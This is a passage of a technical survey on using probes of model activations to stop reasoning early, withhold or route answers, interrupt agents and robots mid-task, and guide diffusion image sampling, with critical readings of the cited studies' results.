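Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split each chain of thought where words such as "wait" and "alternatively" showed the model changing course. A second language model extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and marked it right or wrong. The researchers trained a small probe to predict, from the activation at the end of each piece, whether its answer was right. As the model reasons, the system accepts the first intermediate answer whose predicted chance of being right exceeds a threshold.

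The test used an 8-billion-parameter model and about 500 maths problems. With a threshold of 0.85, the system used 24% fewer tokens than full reasoning, and its accuracy was 88.2% rather than 88.6%, a difference of about two problems. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. With a similar number of tokens, stopping with the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers.

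The threshold may not work as well on other tasks. The probe trained on this maths benchmark had an AUROC of 0.84 there, 0.76 on harder competition problems and 0.63 on logic puzzles. Its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 3 percentage points on the original benchmark and 28 on the competition problems.

The main experiment in which Zhang and colleagues act on the probe's score is early stopping, though Yuan and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration of best-of-N selection and contrast it with their own finding that the probe cannot improve the reasoning. Early stopping is easier than selection. Stopping at a wrong answer lowers accuracy only if the model would have corrected it later, and otherwise it just saves tokens. Selection requires identifying the right solution among several, and it helps only on problems where the solutions differ.

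The two studies also used different kinds of model. Zhang and colleagues used models trained for long reasoning and found that their method worked much worse on an ordinary Llama model. Yuan and colleagues tested selection on ordinary Qwen models. The results are therefore compatible, and neither study shows how well a probe would choose among several complete chains of thought from a reasoning model.

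### Detecting a settled answer

Later studies trained probes to predict the model's final answer, or whether it had settled on one, instead of whether the answer was right. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used an attention probe, which learns how to weight activations from the whole chain of thought so far. Once the probe's confidence is high enough, the system stops generating and returns the option the probe predicts.

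Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and forced it to answer. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, often around the middle of the reasoning. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after that sentence, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. They then trained a probe to detect when the model had settled on an answer, and stopped the reasoning after one or more positive predictions in a row.

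| Study and model | Test | Tokens saved | Share of full accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH | 24% | 99.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, stricter threshold | MATH | 19% | 100% |
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 68% | 97% |
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 50% | 97% |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, one prediction | MATH-500 | 39% | 89% |
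| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, five predictions | MATH-500 | 26% | 98% |

The largest savings came from general-knowledge questions, where Boppana and colleagues could often predict the final answer from the start of the reasoning. These questions may not need a long chain of thought, so a fairer baseline would set a shorter reasoning limit for easy questions.

Scalena and colleagues report in their abstract token savings of up to 55% with negligible impact on performance, but results vary greatly. On a set of logic puzzles, their maths-trained probe saved only 6% of tokens, while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. They also kept only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning, so their savings may not carry over to an ordinary mix of questions. Smaller models seem to allow similar trade-offs. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-4B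 saved 500 tokens per question while accuracy fell by less than 2%.

A system can also detect a settled answer without a probe, by regularly interrupting the reasoning to ask for an answer, but these checks use extra tokens. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tests a schedule with a check every 64 tokens and up to 32 tokens per check, which could add up to half as many tokens again. The paper also warns that a stable answer is not a safe signal to stop. According to *SpecExit* (2025), a phrase such as "Final Answer is" works in maths but not in coding, where the model continues to generate extra text. A probe on the activations needs neither the extra tokens nor the phrase.

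### Withholding an answer

If neither a new sample nor more reasoning is likely to help, the system can decline to answer. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a probe flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. If the system withheld every flagged answer, it would give 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 87% of its answers would be right. It would also withhold 60 right answers.

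Even a probe that only recognises hard questions can help here, so the main practical problem is setting the threshold.

Conformal prediction sets thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. To withhold at most 5% of right answers, for example, a developer can collect the probe's error scores for 99 answers known to be right, sort them from lowest to highest, and withhold any new answer that scores above the 95th. If a new right answer comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. The guarantee can fail if the questions change, and it doesn't ensure that most withheld answers are wrong.

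Ashok and May used a related method to decide when a probe could replace the model's reasoning. Their probe reads the prompt and predicts the answer the model would eventually give. They used held-out examples to find the lowest confidence level at which at least 90% of the predictions were correct. Below that level, the model reasons as usual.

This cut inference compute by an average of 65% across 27 classification datasets. Accuracy rose slightly on average and never fell by more than 1.4 points. When the probe mispredicted the model's answer, that answer was often wrong anyway, so the probe's mistakes lowered accuracy less than one might expect. On datasets left out of training, compute fell by 81% and accuracy by 2.3 points on average.

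Ashok and May also used a probe to predict when the model would decline to answer. The probe was confident on 15% to 83% of the prompts, depending on the dataset, and was right in over 90% of those cases. This saves the computation needed to generate a refusal, but it doesn't stop the model from giving wrong answers.

The 90% level is better understood as a target than as the provable guarantee they describe. Their rule picks a threshold that reaches 90% on the held-out examples, with no margin for sampling error. If 90 of 100 confident predictions are correct, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true rate is about 84%. In their tests on whether the model would follow a required JSON format, the share of confident predictions that were correct fell as low as 84%.

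### Comparing probes with output confidence

Before using a probe to withhold answers, a developer should check whether the model's output probabilities would work as well. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared how well the two predicted which of 135 families of physics questions a model was sensitive to misleading shortcuts on. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The 95% interval ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the result doesn't establish which was better. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 10% of the families where the model wasn't sensitive, the entropy predictor missed 64% of the sensitive families and the probe missed 71%.

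Recalibration, which rescales confidence scores using labelled examples, can also change how probes compare with output confidence. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), probes gave more accurate probabilities than output confidence before recalibration. After both were recalibrated, output confidence generally had the smaller average gap between predicted and actual success rates, but a linear probe still had the lowest squared error.

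Output confidence can't always replace an internal probe. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found almost the same near-zero average entropy for right and wrong answers in small models, so no threshold could separate them.

### Sending questions to a costlier model

Instead of withholding an answer, the system can pass the question to a stronger model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues used five options: two 7-billion-parameter models, and gpt-oss-20b with low, medium or high reasoning effort. A separate probe for each option reads the prompt and predicts the chance of success. The system chooses the option with the highest value of:

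predicted success − λ × cost

Costs range from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much accuracy the user would give up to save money. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap option costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If their predicted chances of success on a hard question are 0.70 and 0.92, their values (chance of success minus λ times cost) are 0.68 and 0.72, so the expensive option is the better choice. The cheap option is better on an easier question where the chances are 0.90 and 0.95, because the values are then 0.88 and 0.75.

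On the MATH benchmark, routing matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b with high effort at about 70% lower cost. On the harder AIME 2025, it matched the best option's 93.3% accuracy and lowered the cost from $1.75 to $1.15. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one more mistake would have lowered accuracy by more than three points. The researchers tried many values of λ to trace the trade-off, so a developer who has to fix λ in advance may do somewhat worse.

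On GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, one of the 7-billion-parameter models answered 94.5% correctly and cost $0.34, compared with 94.4% and $2.40 for high effort. The saving here comes from using the cheaper model for every problem, which requires comparing average accuracy but doesn't require a probe.

The probes became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. For gpt-oss-20b, AUROC fell from 0.78 with low effort to 0.64 with high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A small nonlinear probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 with high effort. The prompt's activations may contain less information about the outcome when more of the computation happens afterwards, so routing could be hardest for the models that are most expensive to run.

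Routing also depends on how much the stronger model would improve the answer. If both models would fail, using the stronger one is a waste. *RouteLMT* (2026) therefore trains its probe to predict the quality gain from using a larger translation model, and finds that this works better than predicting difficulty. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) illustrates the problem. Its router, which uses only the small model's output confidence, gave consistent gains on two multilingual benchmarks but did little better than random routing on a third, where even the large models were right less than 30% of the time.

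A router doesn't need access to the stronger model's activations. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) uses an open model's activations on the prompt to predict which other models, including commercial ones, will answer correctly. Its router outperformed routers based on the meaning of the question. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that basic classifiers on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model were competitive with more complex routers. But *ReLope* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that routing probes became much less accurate in models that also take images as input, so a probe that routes text questions well may need retraining or a different design when users add pictures.

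## Correcting an agent or robot in the middle of a task

A system can also interrupt an agent partway through a task and then let it continue. Unlike ending the run, this keeps the work already done, but it can spoil a run that was going well.

### Rescues and disruptions

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without interruptions. They call it a rescue when the agent fails a task without interruptions but succeeds with them, and a disruption when the reverse happens.

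Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without interruptions, r the share of those failures that become successes, and d the share of successes that become failures. Then:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r + p·d > d, so interruptions help only if:

p > d / (r + d)

In one test of 100 questions, the model Qwen3-8B failed 42 without interruptions. Interruptions corrected 7 of those failures (r of about 0.17) but turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures (d of about 0.19), so the success rate fell from 58% to 54%. At these values of r and d, interruptions would help only an agent that fails more than 53% of the time.

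The same condition applies to the runs that the system interrupts, if all three rates are measured on those runs. A good detector helps because a larger share of the runs it interrupts would otherwise have failed. But even a perfect detector, which never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, can gain at most p·r.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict failure from an agent's steps. This detector is a critic, not a probe, but the trade-off applies to both because the formula doesn't depend on what triggers the interruption.

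The critic's pooled AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.94. When it predicted a chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could interrupt each run up to three times. The researchers tested both methods with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities, which gives four variants. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

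| Benchmark | Agent | No interruptions | Range over four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
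| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the least harmful variant. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the agent had few successes to lose. Vasudev and colleagues treat that gain as evidence of the effect's direction but not its size, because it is close to the smallest effect their test could detect.

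Much of MiniMax's loss came from runs that never produced an answer, whose share rose from 3.3% to 46.1% as repeated interruptions used up the agent's limited steps. The paper also lists 61 rescues and 62 disruptions for MiniMax across HotPotQA and GAIA. Those counts can't be right if its success rate fell this far, so the success rates are the safer evidence.

On HotPotQA, all the disruptions came from interrupting the agent in its first two steps, when it already had the right answer. Allowing interruptions only after step 5 raised Qwen's score from 51% to 53%, still below the 57% it reached without interruptions. On ALFWorld, the same delay eliminated the gain from interrupting.

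The critic was also much less selective in use than its AUROC suggests. In the 100-question test, the system interrupted 78 runs at least three times, although only 42 would have failed, so it must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 51% with the critic and 49% with random interruptions at about the same rate. The study shows that a high AUROC doesn't make interruptions safe, but it is weaker evidence about detectors that rarely flag good runs.

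Vasudev and colleagues estimated the upper limit on such a detector's gains by counting only interruptions of runs that would have failed. On HotPotQA, the limit was 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. Always choosing the better of two complete runs gained 6.7 to 11.0 points, but this requires a second run for every task.

### Testing interruptions on 50 tasks

Before using interruptions, a developer can estimate the failure, rescue and disruption rates on a small set of tasks. Vasudev and colleagues did this for Qwen with 50 ALFWorld tasks and found rates of about 89%, 12% and 56%, respectively. The agent therefore had to fail more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of its tasks for interruptions to help. These rates give a predicted gain of about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, all four variants gained 1.1 to 2.8 points.

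The pilot correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but the disruption rate is hard to estimate for an agent that seldom succeeds. The reported percentages are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks, in which the agent succeeded 16 times and interruptions disrupted 9 of those successes. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. At 80%, the required failure rate would be 87%, just below the observed 89%. A pilot of this size can detect a large loss, but it is unreliable when the observed failure rate is close to the required one.

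Chance also inflates both rates. If an agent solves a task half the time, a second run will turn a failure into a success a quarter of the time, and the reverse equally often, even if the interruptions do nothing. These changes cancel out on average in the net result, but they make interruptions seem to help and harm more than they do.

### Comparing two continuations of the same run

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied an agent's run at a chosen point, then continued one copy with a correction and the other without. The agent, Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld, always chose its most probable next token, so any difference between the copies came from the correction rather than chance.

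The correction was a "refresh", in which the agent looks at its surroundings again. In some runs, the researchers first replaced the agent's latest observation with an outdated one. Across 106 tasks, an immediate refresh rescued 17 runs with outdated observations and disrupted 10. With accurate observations, it rescued 2 and disrupted 6. In a separate set of tasks, a full refresh rescued 10 runs, but 8 of those also succeeded when the system hid the new observation from the agent, so most of these rescues didn't depend on the new information.

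Xiao and colleagues used these paired outcomes to train a system that decides when to refresh. It predicts whether the observation is wrong, whether the run will succeed if it continues, and whether it will succeed after a refresh. On 75 new tasks, each tested under four observation conditions, the system raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 rescues and 2 disruptions. A system that only detected wrong observations, and intervened about as often, reached 72.3%, with 6 rescues and no disruptions. The one-point difference is within the margin of error, so the added benefit of predicting whether a refresh will help is unproven.

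This system uses the agent's visible behaviour, but a developer could train a probe on the same kind of data. The developer would label the data by whether a correction helped, instead of whether the run failed.

Some errors need no outside correction. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs by agents that use websites and desktop software. The agents fixed 725 of these errors (52%) without help, and the share ranged from 33% to 66% across four agents. Even a detector that correctly identifies an error may therefore interrupt an agent that was about to fix it.

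### The Cognitive Companion

*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) used a probe to trigger the correction. The probe is a logistic regression on layer 28 of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model with 42 layers. It averages the activations of the last ten tokens in a reasoning step and predicts whether the model is repeating itself, drifting off topic or stuck. The system checks every two steps and adds guidance to the model's context if the predicted chance of such a problem exceeds 55%. This caused no measurable delay.

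Khan and Khan tested the system on six tasks, with three runs per task for each method. Gemma itself scored the quality of the reasoning. The effects are in standard deviations, relative to runs without a companion:

| Task | Expected problem | Effect of probe-triggered guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Repetition | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Repetition | −0.82 |
| Consciousness | Drifting off topic | +0.87 |
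| Startup design | Drifting off topic | 0.00 |
| Database decision | Few problems | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Few problems | +0.73 |

The average effect is +0.47, but results varied so much that the 95% interval across tasks runs from about −0.6 to 1.5. A version that used Gemma instead of a probe to detect problems averaged +0.05 and took 11% of the running time. Khan and Khan conclude that companions help most with repetitive or open-ended reasoning. The probe's results don't clearly support this, since they were worse on one of the two repetition-prone tasks and better on one of the structured ones.

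The probe's accuracy is also uncertain. Its best cross-validated AUROC, 0.840, comes from an earlier data set of 35 examples, only 10 of which showed degraded reasoning. Gemma labeled those examples too. The six-task experiment produced only three degraded examples, too few to calculate a cross-validated AUROC. Khan and Khan also saw scores match or exceed the baseline in runs where the companion never intervened, which suggests that some of the measured gains are noise.

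Guidance did not improve the quality scores of two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, on any of three tasks. This suggests that very small models may not be able to use the guidance, but the tests used the version without a probe and a crude quality score based mainly on the length and completeness of the answer.

### What to tell the agent

A correction also has to give the agent something it can use. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) tested a recovery prompt that explained what the task required. The prompt alone changed the number of solved tasks from 53 to 52, and invalid actions rose from 1.7 to 2.5 per run because the agent tried more steps that weren't possible at that point. Limiting the agent to 12 suggested actions, without the prompt, raised the number of solved tasks to 58. Using both raised the success rate from about 40% to 82%.

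Specific information helped in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) as well. When a tool failed without reporting an error, the system added a note to the tool's output. Across four models, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. After almost half of the notes, the agent switched to a substitute tool from a list. The notes also had few successful runs to disrupt, because the agents failed 89% of the tasks without them.

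But more detail doesn't always help. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without interruptions, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Probes can also trigger more specific actions than a warning. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, used one to decide when a model should ask a question during its reasoning, and found that the benefit depended largely on how consistent the model's own answers were. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a linear probe predicts whether the agent needs a tool, and the system writes the beginning of the response to match that prediction. This balanced accuracy and cost better than prompting the agent or having it reason about the choice first.

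### Predicting how a robot will fail

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A robot controlled by one may need a different correction for a bad grasp than for a wrong destination. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a probe that predicts both the failure and its type.

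Each time the model plans a short series of movements, the probe, VLA-TuG, averages the activations for each camera and for the instruction. It passes these averages to a small recurrent network, which also retains information from earlier steps. Its outputs include a failure score and probabilities for ten types of failure, such as a failed grasp, a wrong target or a lack of progress. For failed attempts, Podolinsky and colleagues trained the probe only on the steps up to the failure, so that it would learn the warning signs rather than what a task looks like after it has failed.

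One procedure sets the probe's alarm threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, it found an acceptable threshold in 7 of 14 simulated test setups. In those seven, the probe caught 58% of failures in time on familiar tasks, with false alarms in 10% of successful attempts. On unseen tasks, it caught 37%, with false alarms in 15.5%.

Predicting the type of failure was harder. On unseen simulated tasks, the probe's top prediction was correct 20% to 26% of the time, averaged over failure types, compared with 14% for guessing. The correct type was among its top three predictions 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing. For an unseen task on a real robot, its top prediction was barely better than guessing (21.7% against 20%).

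When the score crosses the threshold, the system pauses the robot and uses the predicted type to select a correction. In simulation, there were three:

- For a wrong target or a bad placement, the system moves the gripper a short distance toward the destination.
- For a failed grasp, it moves the gripper sideways, at right angles to its recent motion.
- For any other type, the model plans again from the robot's current position.

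In one demonstration, the robot was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer. The system moved the gripper toward the correct one, and the robot completed the task. The paper's abstract states that steering improves task success, but the evidence consists of selected demonstrations, and an appendix states that the corrections "are not evaluated". Without success rates for runs with and without corrections, it is unknown how often corrections rescue a failing run or disrupt a successful one. Disruption matters because false alarms would also move a robot that was doing the task correctly.

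*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) gives evidence for matching the correction to the type of failure, though it didn't use a probe. Adjusting the position of the robot's base rescued 15 attempts, 11 of which had failed because of navigation or positioning. Adjusting the gripper rescued 10, 9 of which had failed while handling an object. These counts cover only rescued attempts, so they don't show how many successful attempts the same adjustments would disrupt.

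### Predicting goal drift

Failure types may be harder to separate in a language model's activations. *Goal-Drift Probes*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, used linear probes to predict when an ALFWorld agent would lose track of its goal. For Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.989 three steps before the failure, and 0.88 to 0.91 on separately collected runs. The abstract gives no within-task AUROC, so these scores may partly reflect task difficulty.

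The directions that predicted different kinds of failure were very similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.79 (1 would mean identical directions). The study interprets them as a single "about-to-fail" direction. A probe that measures only that direction could trigger a general warning but couldn't select a correction for a particular kind of failure. The abstract presents the probe as a monitor and reports no test of a remedy.

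## Guiding image sampling with gradients from internal features

An image model, unlike an agent, has no step at which it could read a warning and change its plan. A system can instead use the gradient of a probe's score to change the unfinished image directly. The gradient gives how much the score would change if each number in the latent rose slightly. Guidance uses it to adjust the latent slightly at each denoising step, so that the current seed may still produce a good image.

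### Classifier guidance

Let x_t be the noisy image at step t, and let y be a wanted property, such as "contains a dog" or "has no error". Bayes' rule gives the probability of a noisy image among those that will have the property:

p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) · p(y | x_t) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since p(y) is the same for every image, it disappears from the gradient with respect to x_t, written ∇:

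∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first term on the right points toward more probable images, and the second toward images that a classifier rates as more likely to have the property. A diffusion model already supplies the first. Its training images are mixtures of a clean image x_0 and random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 for an almost clean image and close to 0 for almost pure noise. The denoiser's estimate of the noise is ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for its trained weights. For a perfectly trained denoiser, this estimate equals −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(x_t). Adding the classifier's term to the gradient therefore means subtracting it from the noise estimate:

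ε′ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The sampler then uses ε′ instead of the original estimate. The factor λ sets the guidance strength, and λ = 1 matches Bayes' rule.

Dhariwal and Nichol proposed this method, classifier guidance, in 2021. According to *Generative Models* (2026), it improves image fidelity but noticeably reduces diversity. The factor λ in effect raises p(y | x_t) to the power λ. At λ = 1, an image that the classifier rates at 0.9 gets 1.5 times the weight of one that it rates at 0.6. At λ = 10, it gets about 58 times the weight, so sampling concentrates on the few kinds of image that the classifier rates highest.

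The classifier also has to work on noisy images. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers trained without noise lose much of their accuracy on noisy inputs and give unstable gradients. An ordinary classifier can instead be applied to a prediction of the finished image, but then the gradient must pass back through the classifier, any decoder and the whole denoiser at every step.

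### Small heads on the denoiser's features

A small network, or head, on the denoiser's own activations can replace the outside classifier. Suppose the head is a logistic error probe, with p(error | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), and the wanted property is "no error". The gradient with respect to the activation h is then:

∇ log p(no error | h) = −p(error | h) · w

The desired change to h points against the probe's direction w and shrinks as the predicted error falls. Backpropagation converts this into a change to the latent by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers between the latent and h.

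*Readout Guidance* (2023) turned the idea into a general method, after earlier work had tried it for depth, sketches and aesthetics. It uses Stable Diffusion models, whose denoiser is a U-Net. The first half of a U-Net (the encoder) compresses the image into a small bottleneck, the second half (the decoder) expands it again, and skip connections carry information from one half to the other around the bottleneck. The heads combine features from the decoder layers into a map of the image, such as a stick figure showing a person's pose. The update uses a distance instead of a class probability:

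ε′ = ε_θ(x_t, t) + s · ∇ d(r, f(x_t))

Here r is the pose the user wants, f(x_t) is the head's current estimate, d is the distance between them, and s is the strength. The researchers trained the pose head on up to 8,500 noised photographs, with labels from OpenPose, an existing pose detector. Training took 37 minutes for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and under two and a half hours for the larger SDXL.

They then gave SDXL 100 target poses and measured the share of body points that landed close to the right place:

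| Method | Training images for pose control | Points in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | None | 1.2% |
| Readout head | 100 | 15.2% |
| Readout head | 1,000 | 19.7% |
| Readout head | 8,500 | 24.3% |
| T2I-Adapter | 3 million | 24.1% |
| T2I-Adapter and readout head | 3 million and 8,500 | 54.5% |

T2I-Adapter is a separate network that feeds the target pose into the image model. Combining it with the head comes closest to correcting errors, because the adapter often gets a pose nearly right and the gradient fixes the remaining error. OpenPose both labelled the training images and scored the results, so some of the measured improvement may come from the head learning OpenPose's quirks. But a separate measure of image quality also improved slightly.

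Guidance takes more time and memory, mostly because of backpropagation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the time per image from 10.7 to 32.7 seconds, about as long as generating three images without guidance, and raised memory use from 8.5 to 11.9 gigabytes.

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, avoided most of this cost by changing the bottleneck activation instead of the latent:

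h′ = h − γ · ∇L

L is a loss computed from the head's predictions, and γ is the strength. The decoder half of the U-Net then estimates the noise from h′, so the gradient only passes through the head, a single linear layer. This was about seven times as fast as guiding with an image classifier on the forecast. The heads needed 2,000 training images, and even with 500 their accuracy was above 90% at most denoising steps.

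The goal was demographic balance, so the loss compares the makeup of a batch of about 100 faces with a target, such as half men and half women. Guidance reduced the gender imbalance from the equivalent of a 63–37 split to about 53–47. It also improved (lowered) the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a reference set. The reference set was itself balanced, so some of that improvement comes from the balance and not from better-looking faces.

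Parihar and colleagues also sorted female faces into four groups by their distance from a gender classifier's decision boundary, then guided them all toward male. The two closest groups changed easily, while the two farthest became distorted. A batch target avoids this problem because it can be met mostly by changing the easy cases. Guidance from an error probe has to correct particular images, and the errors it detects most confidently may be the hardest to correct without distortion. It might be better to regenerate those images from a new seed and guide only the borderline cases, but neither study tested this. Their heads measure pose, depth, edges, appearance or demographic traits, and none predicts errors.

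A more recent method, *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026), shortens the backward pass without changing the bottleneck. It computes the gradient of an outside reward model only back to the attention values in one late block. It changes those values to make the prediction slightly worse, then moves the image away from that prediction. On two versions of FLUX.2-klein, *RadAG* achieved the highest target reward in every setting and took 30% to 65% less time than other reward-guided methods. The reward is most sensitive to attention on the objects in a picture. In 100 test prompts, 55% of the most sensitive positions fell on the object being examined, which covered 15% of the image on average.

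### Raising attention to a neglected object

Missing objects leave a sign in the cross-attention maps, so a system can correct them without a trained probe. *Attend-and-Excite* takes the 16×16 attention map of each object word s in the prompt, smooths it and calls the result A_s. Its loss is:

L = max over s of (1 − max A_s)

The inner maximum finds where a word has its strongest attention, and the outer one selects the word whose peak is weakest. If the peak is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the two terms are 0.3 and 0.8. The loss is then 0.8, and its gradient strengthens only the dog. The system moves the latent z a step of size α down this gradient:

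z′ = z − α · ∇L

At three points in the first half of sampling, the system repeats the update until every object's peak reaches a minimum, which is 0.05 at the first point, 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third. A limit of 20 updates keeps it from repeating the update indefinitely.

A captioning model described each finished image, and CLIP measured the similarity between the caption and the prompt. For prompts naming two animals, the average similarity rose from 0.767 with ordinary Stable Diffusion to 0.806 with Attend-and-Excite, and gains on the other prompts were similar. In a study where 65 people chose among sets of images from four methods, Attend-and-Excite received 77% to 91% of the votes, compared with 2% to 14% for Stable Diffusion. Strengthening one object weakened the other only slightly, with CLIP's score for the more recognisable of the two falling by 2% to 3%. This drop is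 unsurprising because the two objects have to share the picture.

The time per image rose from 5.6 seconds to 9.7, or 15.4 when the system repeated updates. A user could make two ordinary images in 11.2 seconds and keep the better one. The study gave every method the same number of images, so it doesn't show which use of the time is better.

Too many guidance updates push the latent outside the range the model can handle, and the images become incoherent. Continuing the updates past the halfway point also added artifacts. The method can't add knowledge that the model lacks, and unusual combinations, such as an elephant with a sombrero, tended to look less realistic.

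### Steering without gradients

A system can also find a useful direction in advance and add it to the activations during sampling. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, use this update:

H′ = H + c · ‖H‖ · V

H contains the activations of one block of the denoiser, ‖H‖ is their overall size, V is a direction of length 1, and c is the strength. The system runs the denoiser once normally and once with H replaced by H′, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions of the finished image.

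To find V, the researchers add noise to labelled images, record the activations and train a classifier to separate the target class from all other images. V combines the directions in which the classifier's output changes most. At the noisiest steps, where these activations contain little information about the class, a second correction uses simple statistics of the target images, such as their average.

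On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the results were:

| Method | Images of the right class | FID | Time for 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFG | 77.1% | 73.9 | 101.7 s |
| Classifier guidance | 86.0% | 41.9 | 6.9 s |
| Activation steering at all steps | 94.8% | 40.3 | 6.8 s |
| Steering with the high-noise correction | 96.6% | 41.4 | 6.2 s |

TFG applies an ordinary classifier to the forecast and backpropagates through the denoiser. The complete steering method was 16 times as fast as TFG but took only 10% less time than classifier guidance, so most of the speedup over TFG comes from avoiding the denoiser's backward pass. On four ImageNet classes, the steering method produced the right class 75.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for TFG, and took 7.9 seconds per image instead of 79.7. The faster sampling makes up for the 25 minutes of preparation after about 22 images.

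Accuracy and image quality didn't always improve together. On faces with a requested gender and age, accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 75.2% for TFG, but image quality measured clearly worse. The choice of direction also matters. For the kuvasz, a white dog breed, a direction based on the difference between average activations produced the right breed in 6.2% of images, mostly similar standing profiles. The learned direction reached 30.5%, and many of its errors were other large, pale dogs.

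Wang and colleagues steer toward classes and visual attributes. A developer could use the same procedure with images labelled as successes and failures, but the resulting direction would also reflect anything that tends to accompany failure. In the face data, 97% of the blond people are women, so a direction for "blond" can also change gender. Similarly, a direction for "no missing objects" might favour simpler scenes.

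### Probes trained on failures

Very little work uses probes that predict errors to guide image sampling. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a probe on the internal features of failed images and then followed its gradient during sampling. Cui et al. and Guo et al. built probes that could supply such gradients, but used them only to choose among candidates.

Methods that reduce visual errors during sampling rely on other signals. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) uses a classifier to guide each step toward the class that is most probable at that point. This could help because some errors seem to blend different kinds of image, and *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found that low-quality images usually occur near the boundaries between classes. But the classifier learns from class labels, not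 failures, and needs separate training on noisy images.

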